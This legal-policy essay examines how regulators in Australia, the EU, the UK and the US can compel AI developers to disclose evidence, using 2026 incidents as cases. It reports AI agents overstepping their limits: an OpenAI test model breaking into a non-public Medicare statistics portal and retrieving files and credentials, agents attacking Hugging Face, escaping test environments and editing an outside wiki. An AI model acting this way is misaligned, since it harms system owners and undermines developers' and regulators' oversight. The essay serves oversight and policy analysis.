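# Compelled disclosure of evidence by AI developers to regulators: who sets its scope, and whether its basis must be public

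## What it means to compel evidence from an AI developer

Compelled disclosure means giving evidence to a public authority under a legal duty enforced by a penalty or a court order. Tax inspectors and competition authorities have relied on it for generations, but its use on artificial intelligence is recent. There it mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Evidence here means anything that bears on a developer's compliance or a model's risk, including documents, test results, logs, testimony and access to the model itself.

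Developers publish some of this evidence voluntarily. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas, including safety and security practices and pre-release testing. It recommended that lawmakers "trust but verify" by drawing on the industry's expertise while also setting up independent ways to check its claims. Verifying is harder than trusting because a regulator cannot check a company's account with material that the company picked to support it.

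### What the developer can see

Test results are the most familiar example. Before a release, a developer's staff test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. They choose the tests, the number of attempts and which results to publish. An outsider can test the released product, but it usually has safeguards that the developer added, so the outsider learns little about what the model could do without them.

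Logs are less familiar and probably matter more now. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its log is the record of those steps. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. OpenAI used its own models to help read the data, on around 7,000 dedicated processors, which cost more than 500,000 US dollars a day. Few if any regulators could receive that much data and make sense of it. An order for "all the logs" would therefore achieve little, and whoever narrows it needs to know how the developer's records are organised.

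Security records are a third kind of evidence. They show which passwords an agent held, which alarms went off, and when an employee first noticed the problem, so they establish the dates that determine any reporting deadline. Another kind is evidence of internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released to the public. Outsiders face a more basic difficulty here because they may not know the model exists.

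Outsiders sometimes find traces of what AI agents have done. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company added that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. The researchers succeeded because the wiki kept a public history of its edits, which most computer systems that an agent might enter do not.

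### The Medicare portal

One such system belonged to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency operates a website with statistics on the use of health care. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not mean to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and the model was supposed to use published figures. Instead it got into the non-public part of the statistics service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's later statement at length.

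This happened on 18 June in the United States (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, during a review that the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff found the email the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the email nine days after it was sent.

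The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the defence minister as saying that the portal held only aggregated data. The case is useful because it shows how completely the government depended on the company for evidence about the government's own computers. Government systems had not detected the intrusion, and the government learned of it from OpenAI, a company on another continent. Information Age reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed before a parliamentary committee that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

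The account OpenAI sent was also incomplete. In the email, its team wrote that their review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Eighteen days later the company published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to extracts printed by IT-Online. The team may have learned more in the meantime. The email had offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but a company that offers evidence voluntarily decides what to include.

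A legal duty to report would have helped only in part. Twelve weeks passed between the access and the email. For the last four, OpenAI knew and had not told Australia, and Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. A deadline running from discovery would have shortened that period. But OpenAI had apparently not noticed the access during the first eight weeks, so a law would have to require monitoring as well as disclosure to shorten those. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours.

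### Four forms of compulsion

Legal systems have several ways to compel evidence from an unwilling or slow company, and each requires the authority to know something different beforehand.

A standing duty obliges a developer to file or report at set times, or after set events, without being asked. It suits cases like the Medicare portal, where the authority does not know there is anything to ask about. California has had such a duty in force since January 2026, for what its statute calls critical safety incidents. Australia plans one. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies will have to report at once when their models "go rogue". But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident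 Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Ministers intend to bring in legislation in 2027, so Australia has no such duty yet.

A demand for documents is an order to a named developer to supply specified evidence, such as the request for information that the European Commission can send under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act. Its scope is the evidence, models, period and people it covers. Its basis is the legal authority for it and the regulator's reasons for making it. A demand can obtain much more detailed evidence than a standing duty because the regulator can shape it to a particular suspicion. But the regulator must first have that suspicion, so in July nobody in Canberra could have demanded the logs of 18 June.

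An order for access or inspection requires the developer to open up an office, a computer system or the model itself, rather than send documents about it. Such access is especially important for AI because it lets an assessor test the model directly instead of relying on the developer's description. With black-box access, the assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also shows its internal workings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not allow independent checks of their models. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the skilled assessors would come from. This is a fair question because inspectors who cannot design good tests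 would gain little from access.

Testimony under oath can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as why a security team waited four weeks. The witness must answer questions, and a deliberate lie is a crime. The US Federal Trade Commission can use a civil investigative demand to order testimony, documents or answers before any lawsuit.

Kwon's testimony at the Sydney hearing on 6 October resembled compelled evidence but seems to have been voluntary. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and the company sent Kwon. The article mentions neither a summons nor an oath. Kwon was frank, and his admissions are among the most informative evidence in the affair, but the committee heard from a witness the company had chosen, on matters he was willing to discuss.

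Criminal investigators have their own powers to obtain evidence, including search warrants. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, argued in an interview with Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion into computers before writing new laws for AI. Police can obtain evidence this way only if they have grounds to suspect an offence, and it is unclear whether an intrusion that no human intended is one. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

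### The regulator and the public

All four forms send evidence to a public authority, but none of them by itself makes the evidence public. This matters because some evidence loses its value or becomes dangerous once it is public. A developer's training methods, for example, may well be trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. A precise description of how an agent got into a server would help the next intruder as much as the server's owner. An authority can receive both kinds of evidence in confidence.

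When a company publishes a test, rival researchers can find errors in it and customers can act on it, which confidential disclosure does not allow. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted rules that make companies publish information about their systems, alongside third-party evaluation and the reporting of adverse events. But a regulator with the legal power to compel evidence can ask the company follow-up questions and expect answers, unlike a reader of a published report.

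In the Medicare case, the government and the public learned very different things at very different times. Services Australia had OpenAI's email on 10 September, and Albanese told the public of the breach on 24 September. The tabled messages, almost 100 pages, came out on 23 November after a senator requested them, so much of the detailed public chronology comes from the government's correspondence rather than the developer's records. The government released its rapid review's recommendations but has withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

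### What consent is worth

Governments have learned most of what they know about unreleased models by agreement with developers. The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, which Mint describes as routinely testing advanced models before their public release "on a voluntary basis". As a technical adviser, AISI can tell ministers what evidence they need or what the evidence shows, but it cannot order anyone to supply it.

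Voluntary access worked well for some time. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, credited "trusted relationships" for access of this kind. The argument has some merit, because a company that cooperates willingly may lend its engineers, explain its results and show things that no statute lists, while a company under orders has reason to give only what the order covers.

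The limits of the arrangement became clear in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee by letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended this as the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company responded to ITPro's request for confirmation. Mint treats Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 as compliance with the White House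 request. That is possible, but Politico's report concerned models that the companies launched on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1.

If the report is right, the White House made a request and did not compel anything, and AISI had in effect done the same. A company that receives requests from two governments will probably favour the one on whose territory it operates. A British statute would not have removed that pressure, but it would have created consequences for refusing and required any refusal to be open. The British government has not yet taken this step, but LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents* reports the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that it could regulate if voluntary testing no longer protected the public sufficiently.

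Britain does have an authority with powers over the same companies, but only where personal data are involved. It is the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's office in autumn 2026 and keeps the abbreviation ICO. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can demand information with an information notice, inspect an organisation with an assessment notice, and fine those who ignore either.

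The ICO does not appear to have used these powers on the agent incidents of 2026. In August it said that it was "monitoring developments closely". In October it announced that it had "made enquiries" with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and that it had contacted several developers and their testing partners to establish what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place at the time. It described the enquiries as ongoing and mentioned no notice. In the same release it referred to its "formal investigation" of Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, and said that it had paused its ordinary engagement with xAI when it opened that investigation. The contrast suggests that the enquiries about agents were less formal, which would fit the ICO's policy, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, of working with developers that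 "engage constructively". On 24 November Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, promised continued close supervision and new guidance in spring 2027 in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, and also mentioned no notice.

There is no public sign that the ICO compelled anyone, but a press release that doesn't mention a notice is weak evidence that none was served, because a regulator can serve one without announcing it. An enquiry from the ICO also differs somewhat from a request from AISI, because the recipient knows that an order may follow a poor answer and may answer more fully for that reason.

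The companies that received the ICO's letters know whether the letters were requests or orders, what period and which models they covered, and what reasons the regulator gave, but the public does not. Any power to compel evidence from an AI developer therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the legislature, the regulator, a court, or the technical advisers who understand the systems set the scope of a demand. The second is whether its basis is disclosed only to the developer or also to the public.

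## What the European Union can demand under the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation that the European Union adopted in 2024. It covers companies that place AI models on the European market, which it calls providers, wherever they have their headquarters. For general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, the European Commission, the EU's executive, alone enforces the Act, through its AI Office. Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

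For that first year the Commission depended on developers' consent, much as the UK still does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the position in May 2026. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

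### Documents that must exist already

Articles 53 and 55 require providers to keep records, so that there are documents for regulators to demand. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, with exemptions for some open-source ones. According to the European Commission's published answers about the Act, the technical file must cover the model's architecture, training process, training and test data, and consumption of computing power and energy. The company keeps the file and hands it over if the AI Office asks for it. National authorities that need the file can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

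Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm because their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as additions). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

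Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Officials can therefore learn that a large model exists before its release, which helps with the problem of internal deployment, though they learn little about how the model behaves. Another European Commission page lists what providers file through a secure platform without being asked, including these notifications, incident reports, and reports on each model's safety. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

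The EU's legislature has therefore set part of the scope itself by listing documents in the law. The Commission decides what to ask for beyond that list.

### Talking before asking

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending a request, but it doesn't have to. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. This order is Commission policy, and Article 91 doesn't make a failed dialogue a condition for a request, so a provider could hardly refuse to answer on the ground that talks were going well.

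Dialogue lets a company's engineers explain how they keep their records before officials decide what to ask for. But the fines for misleading information apply to answers to a formal request, so a provider risks less by answering vaguely in a meeting.

### The request for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the Commission may request the documents that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing whether the provider complies with the Act. On this wording, the necessity test applies only to the additional information. The legislature has already decided that the documents are relevant, so the Commission does not have to argue their relevance in each request.

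Any other information the Commission requests under Article 91 must be necessary for assessing whether the provider is meeting its legal duties. The Commission could not use the article to learn about AI in general. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad, so a great deal of evidence is relevant to it. For instance, the log of an agent that left its test environment would help to show whether the provider's safeguards worked as the provider had described.

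It is less clear whether a provider must produce information that it does not yet have. OpenAI's search of its own data for agent incidents shows that a company can hold data without knowing what is in it. The phrase "additional information" is broad enough to cover an answer that takes work to compile, and an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. But EU institutions must act proportionately even where an article does not mention it, and this would probably limit how large a search officials could order to answer one question.

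A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider must answer. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

### Access to the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model as well as request documents about it. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but it makes the decision itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for an evaluation. The first is to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient", so officials must try documents first. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, which does not require trying documents first. For example, if officials suspected that a model could break into hospital networks,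 they could ask for access without waiting for the company's documents.

The article does not define "insufficient". An answer may be insufficient because the company left something out, or because the Commission asked something no document could settle, such as what a model would do with its safeguards removed. The second reading would let the Commission test models in more cases. It is also more natural, since the point of testing a model is to learn what its documentation cannot show.

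For an evaluation, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which other software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs, so it normally gives black-box access. Source code is the text of the programs the developer's staff wrote. Neither necessarily includes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and in which most of a language model's abilities lie, and Article 92 does not mention them. "Further appropriate technical means" may well cover weights, because white-box testing is hardly possible without them, but I expect a developer would strongly resist any request for a copy.

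That last fear is reasonable, because stolen weights would let someone else run the model. The Decoder reports that Politico asked in May how the Commission would protect any access it obtained, and that Regnier gave no specifics. Testing on the developer's own machines would reduce the danger, and Article 92 does not rule it out.

The AI Office also needs people who can do the testing. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It also requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation, on how evaluations work and how the experts are selected. A committee of member states votes on the drafts, so national governments have some influence over the evaluation procedure, but not over which models are evaluated.

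### Purpose and reasons

Requests for information under Article 91 and requests for access under Article 92 must both state a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and the relevant fines. Two small differences affect what a developer learns about the basis of a demand. Article 91(4) requires the Commission to specify the information it wants, which Article 92(4) does not expressly require for access. Article 92(4) requires "the purpose and reasons of the request", while Article 91(4) mentions only the purpose.

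A purpose is what the Commission wants the evidence for, such as checking whether a provider monitors its models after release. If the Commission also gave reasons, it would explain why it wants to check this provider now, for example because a whistleblower reported that the monitoring had stopped. A developer that knows only the purpose will find it harder to judge whether the questions go further than the suspicion justifies.

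The difference can be defended, because opening up a model is more intrusive than sending a file, and a company that knows exactly what officials suspect can shape its written answers accordingly. But a request for "additional information" may also be extensive, and its recipient would then have fewer grounds to examine than a company asked for limited API access.

Article 94 may entitle providers to know the grounds for a request for information as well as its purpose. As adopted in 2024, it gives them the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on market surveillance, the official checking of products on sale. That regulation requires authorities to state the "exact grounds" of any measure, decision or order, tell the company what remedies it has, and normally hear it first. Providers could claim these rights if a request for information counts as an order. The drafters probably did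 not intend this, because Article 91 has its own shorter list of what a request must state, which would be unnecessary if the longer list applied. A court would have to settle the question.

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires the Commission to publish a request. Article 78, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission and the experts it uses to respect the confidentiality of the trade secrets and source code they receive. It also requires authorities to request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and to delete the data once they no longer need them. This is a tighter test than the "necessary" of Article 91, so a developer that objects to a broad request is likely to cite Article 78.

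### What follows from the evidence

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission can next ask of a provider where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54 (the latter requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there), or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", so documents alone are not enough. If the provider offers commitments in a dialogue at this stage, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

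Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine under Article 101 as 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros, and for one with a turnover of 20 billion the maximum is 600 million. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, answers it inaccurately or obstructs an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

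The same maximum fine applies to a breach of the safety duties. This is sensible, because if the fine for withholding evidence were lower, a company that had breached those duties could pay less by withholding the evidence. The temptation doesn't disappear entirely, since a company that successfully conceals a breach pays neither fine.

### The scientific panel

The Act also gives the Commission a panel of independent scientists. The panel has 60 members and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Like Britain's AISI, it gives technical advice, but it has two formal ways to prompt the Commission to act.

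Under Article 90, the panel can issue a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but it does not have to. It can also investigate a systemic risk without an alert.

Under Article 91(3), the Commission may request information from a provider after the panel makes a "duly substantiated request", if access to the information is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks. This is the only test in Articles 91 to 93 that expressly requires proportionality, probably because the evidence serves the panel's advisory work, which may extend beyond any one company's compliance.

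The paragraph also appears to contain a drafting error. It cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, but in the Act as adopted those are in Article 68(3), and Article 92 cites Article 68(2) for the criteria that experts must meet. A developer's lawyers might raise this, but I doubt a court would invalidate a request because of it.

The word "may" leaves the decision to the Commission in both cases. The Commission can decline to act on an alert, and can refuse to ask for evidence the panel wants or ask for less of it. The panel can make a refusal uncomfortable by giving good reasons in writing, but it cannot overrule one.

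### Requests about AI systems

The Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-6 Astra, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which is a product built around a model. National authorities supervise most systems, but the AI Office supervises those from the same provider as the underlying model and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

For these systems, the Mondaq note describes two kinds of request. A company can decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. If the Commission makes the request by decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. For models, every request under Article 91 is binding. Under a new Article 75a, the AI Office can also inspect the premises of these systems' providers and interview people there. Articles 91 to 93 include no power to enter a model developer's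 offices. The Commission can therefore inspect OpenAI's premises over ChatGPT, but must rely on documents and technical access for the underlying model.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 between Monday 24 and Wednesday 26 August 2026, though published accounts disagree about the day. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that a spokesman confirmed the requests on the Wednesday. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives the 24th. The Mondaq note gives the 29th, which cannot be right because the spokesman had confirmed the requests three days earlier. The 29th may be the date of a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen,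 which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on that weekend.

One group of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had asked what the companies had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she told journalists the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on carrying out these external evaluations. Developers thus learned something about the standard officials would use to judge their answers.

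The other group of requests, which concerned copyright, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. The Commission asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they complied with copyright law. A missing summary is a breach that anyone can notice. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab had already counted the summaries from public sources and estimated that about 20 models lacked one. The Commission could therefore choose these recipients without inside knowledge, but it had no comparable public list of security failings.

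Accounts also differ on the number of companies. The Mondaq note puts more than 30 in the copyright group alone. But Regnier gave "more than 30" as the total for both subjects, and in October Virkkunen put about 10 in the safety group and about 20 in the copyright group. Her figures add up to roughly his total, so the note probably mistook the combined total for the copyright figure.

Regnier named no recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes him as saying that these were "simple requests for information" (in translation) and that dialogue with all the companies was continuing. He seems to have meant "simple" in the everyday sense, since Article 91 required the companies to answer, and dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) describes the requests as binding.

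### The questions about rogue agents

The Commission first learned of the summer's incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. They did so before the enforcement powers began on 2 August.

On 9 October dpa reported that, according to Virkkunen, OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies had received requests. Later that month Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described an investigation of the two American companies and a request about incidents involving their agents. The subjects it lists (security, external evaluation and monitoring) are the same as in August, so this may not be a second round, though it looks like one. The article also reports that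 the AI Office followed the scientific panel's advice, but does not mention a qualified alert or a formal request from the panel.

Virkkunen's account in November makes a separate October request less likely. She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first request and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. She added that OpenAI and Anthropic had since been sent more specific questions about the incidents, a step that ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates to Friday 6 November. The October reports were therefore probably about the August requests, whose recipients had only just become known. She still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open, so the term "investigation" was premature in October.

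In its November questions, the Commission asks how many incidents there were, which of them happened in Europe, and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the reports gave no overall picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The reports may be incomplete partly because the duty covers only "serious" incidents. An intrusion that did as little direct harm as the one into the Medicare portal might not qualify.

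OpenAI and Anthropic could also object that the Act does not cover these events, since several of the models were in testing. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face.

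I find this answer hard to fit to the Act's wording. The Commission's guidance defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the EU market, for instance through an API or a download, or in some cases using it internally to provide a service. A developer whose agent escapes has not made anything available. The Commission has a better argument for models released later, because Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use. Evidence about an escape during testing would bear on whether the provider had assessed and reduced those risks. The argument is much weaker for an experimental model the company never means to release, like the one in the Medicare case. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

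## What American regulators and legislators can demand

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, so no American office has a power as direct as the one in Article 91. American authorities can still compel evidence using state laws and powers that Congress created for other purposes. What an official can demand from OpenAI depends on the official's office and whether the evidence is relevant to that office's work.

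### How the Federal Trade Commission issues a demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the agency send a civil investigative demand when it suspects a company of "unfair or deceptive" practices.

The agency's lawyers draft the demand, but a commissioner has to sign it, under a resolution that the Commission has passed. One resolution can support many demands. In November 2023 the Commission passed a ten-year resolution covering investigations of products and services that use AI or are claimed to use it. Any commissioner can now sign a demand that falls within that resolution without another Commission vote.

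A demand must state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the provision of law that applies to it. It must also describe the documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and set a date for producing them. The statement of the conduct can be very general. When the FTC investigated OpenAI in 2023, it described the subject as whether the company had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy, data security or risks of harm to consumers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* lists some of the agency's requests, including all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities or accuracy of OpenAI's products, and documents on research into how consumers understood them. OpenAI could learn from this which law it might have broken, but much less about what had made the agency suspicious.

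If a company ignores an FTC demand, the agency cannot fine it and must ask a federal district court to order compliance. The company risks penalties for contempt only if it disobeys that order. The European Commission can itself fine a provider that answers incompletely. A company that objects to an FTC demand must first discuss it with the agency's staff, and can then petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it. Companies probably win most of their concessions in the private discussion, because petitions are public and few companies want to reveal that a regulator is investigating them. Courts are unlikely to narrow a demand, since they generally enforce it if the evidence is reasonably relevant to a lawful investigation.

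### Study orders under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the agency question companies that it does not suspect of wrongdoing. The FTC says the section authorises "wide-ranging studies that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose".

The agency has used it on AI developers at least twice. In January 2024 it sent "compulsory orders" to Amazon, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI (O'Brien 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). The commissioners approved the orders by three votes to none, and the companies had 45 days to respond. The questions concerned three investments, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI. According to the FTC's announcement, they covered decisions about product releases, the topics of the partners' regular meetings, and anything the companies had given to other governments, including foreign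 ones, in related inquiries. In September 2025 the agency sent orders to seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions and their effects on children.

A study order is useful when a regulator does not yet know what to suspect. The FTC could, for instance, ask every frontier developer how often its agents had entered outside computer systems, and compare the answers. But the agency usually reports its findings only after analysing all the answers, which can take years (Claims Journal, 2025). The staff report on the 2024 partnerships appeared after about one year, which is quick for such a study but still slow given how fast the AI industry changes.

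### The demands of October 2026

On Wednesday 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. These details come from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, as reported in Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). The agency confirmed only that it had subpoenaed the two companies over potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

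The FTC's investigation of agents that broke into computers includes marketing materials, probably because the agency has no authority over AI safety as such and must show that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. If a developer told customers that it tests models in secure environments, but its incident records showed that agents had repeatedly escaped from them, the advertisements and records together would be evidence of deception. Neither would prove much alone. Unfairness is harder to show, because the Act requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and the best-known victims of the agents in 2026 were a technology company and government agencies. Consumer protection law is hardest to apply to an experimental model that no customer ever used, like the one in the Medicare case.

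The source also told Axios that the FTC would make top executives testify about their products, and would later send demands to outside AI organisations. An obvious candidate for such a demand is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's agreement. Its researchers have seen evidence inside OpenAI that the FTC's lawyers have not. A contract can stop an outside assessor from volunteering what it saw, but a confidentiality clause is normally no defence against a compulsory demand. Such demands might also make developers more cautious about letting assessors in, since a regulator could obtain anything the assessors wrote down.

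Later in October, officials confirmed that they had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at several other AI companies that they did not name, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report rogue behaviour immediately. Whatever the instruction's legal force, the companies know that Ferguson can also sign a civil investigative demand, so the line between a request and a demand is less clear.

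State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (eWeek, 2026) counted 42 states and listed the features that interested them, such as the chatbot's memory and agreeable tone. It also noted that a company must disclose an investigation of this size in its filings before it sells shares to the public, so investors may learn of a subpoena that no regulator has announced. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands. If their case survives its early stages, they can also obtain evidence through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant material under a judge's supervision.

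### The Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

The federal government briefly had a power aimed at frontier models themselves. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and obtain information from it, for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model of military significance. Until the department set a technical definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's present threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

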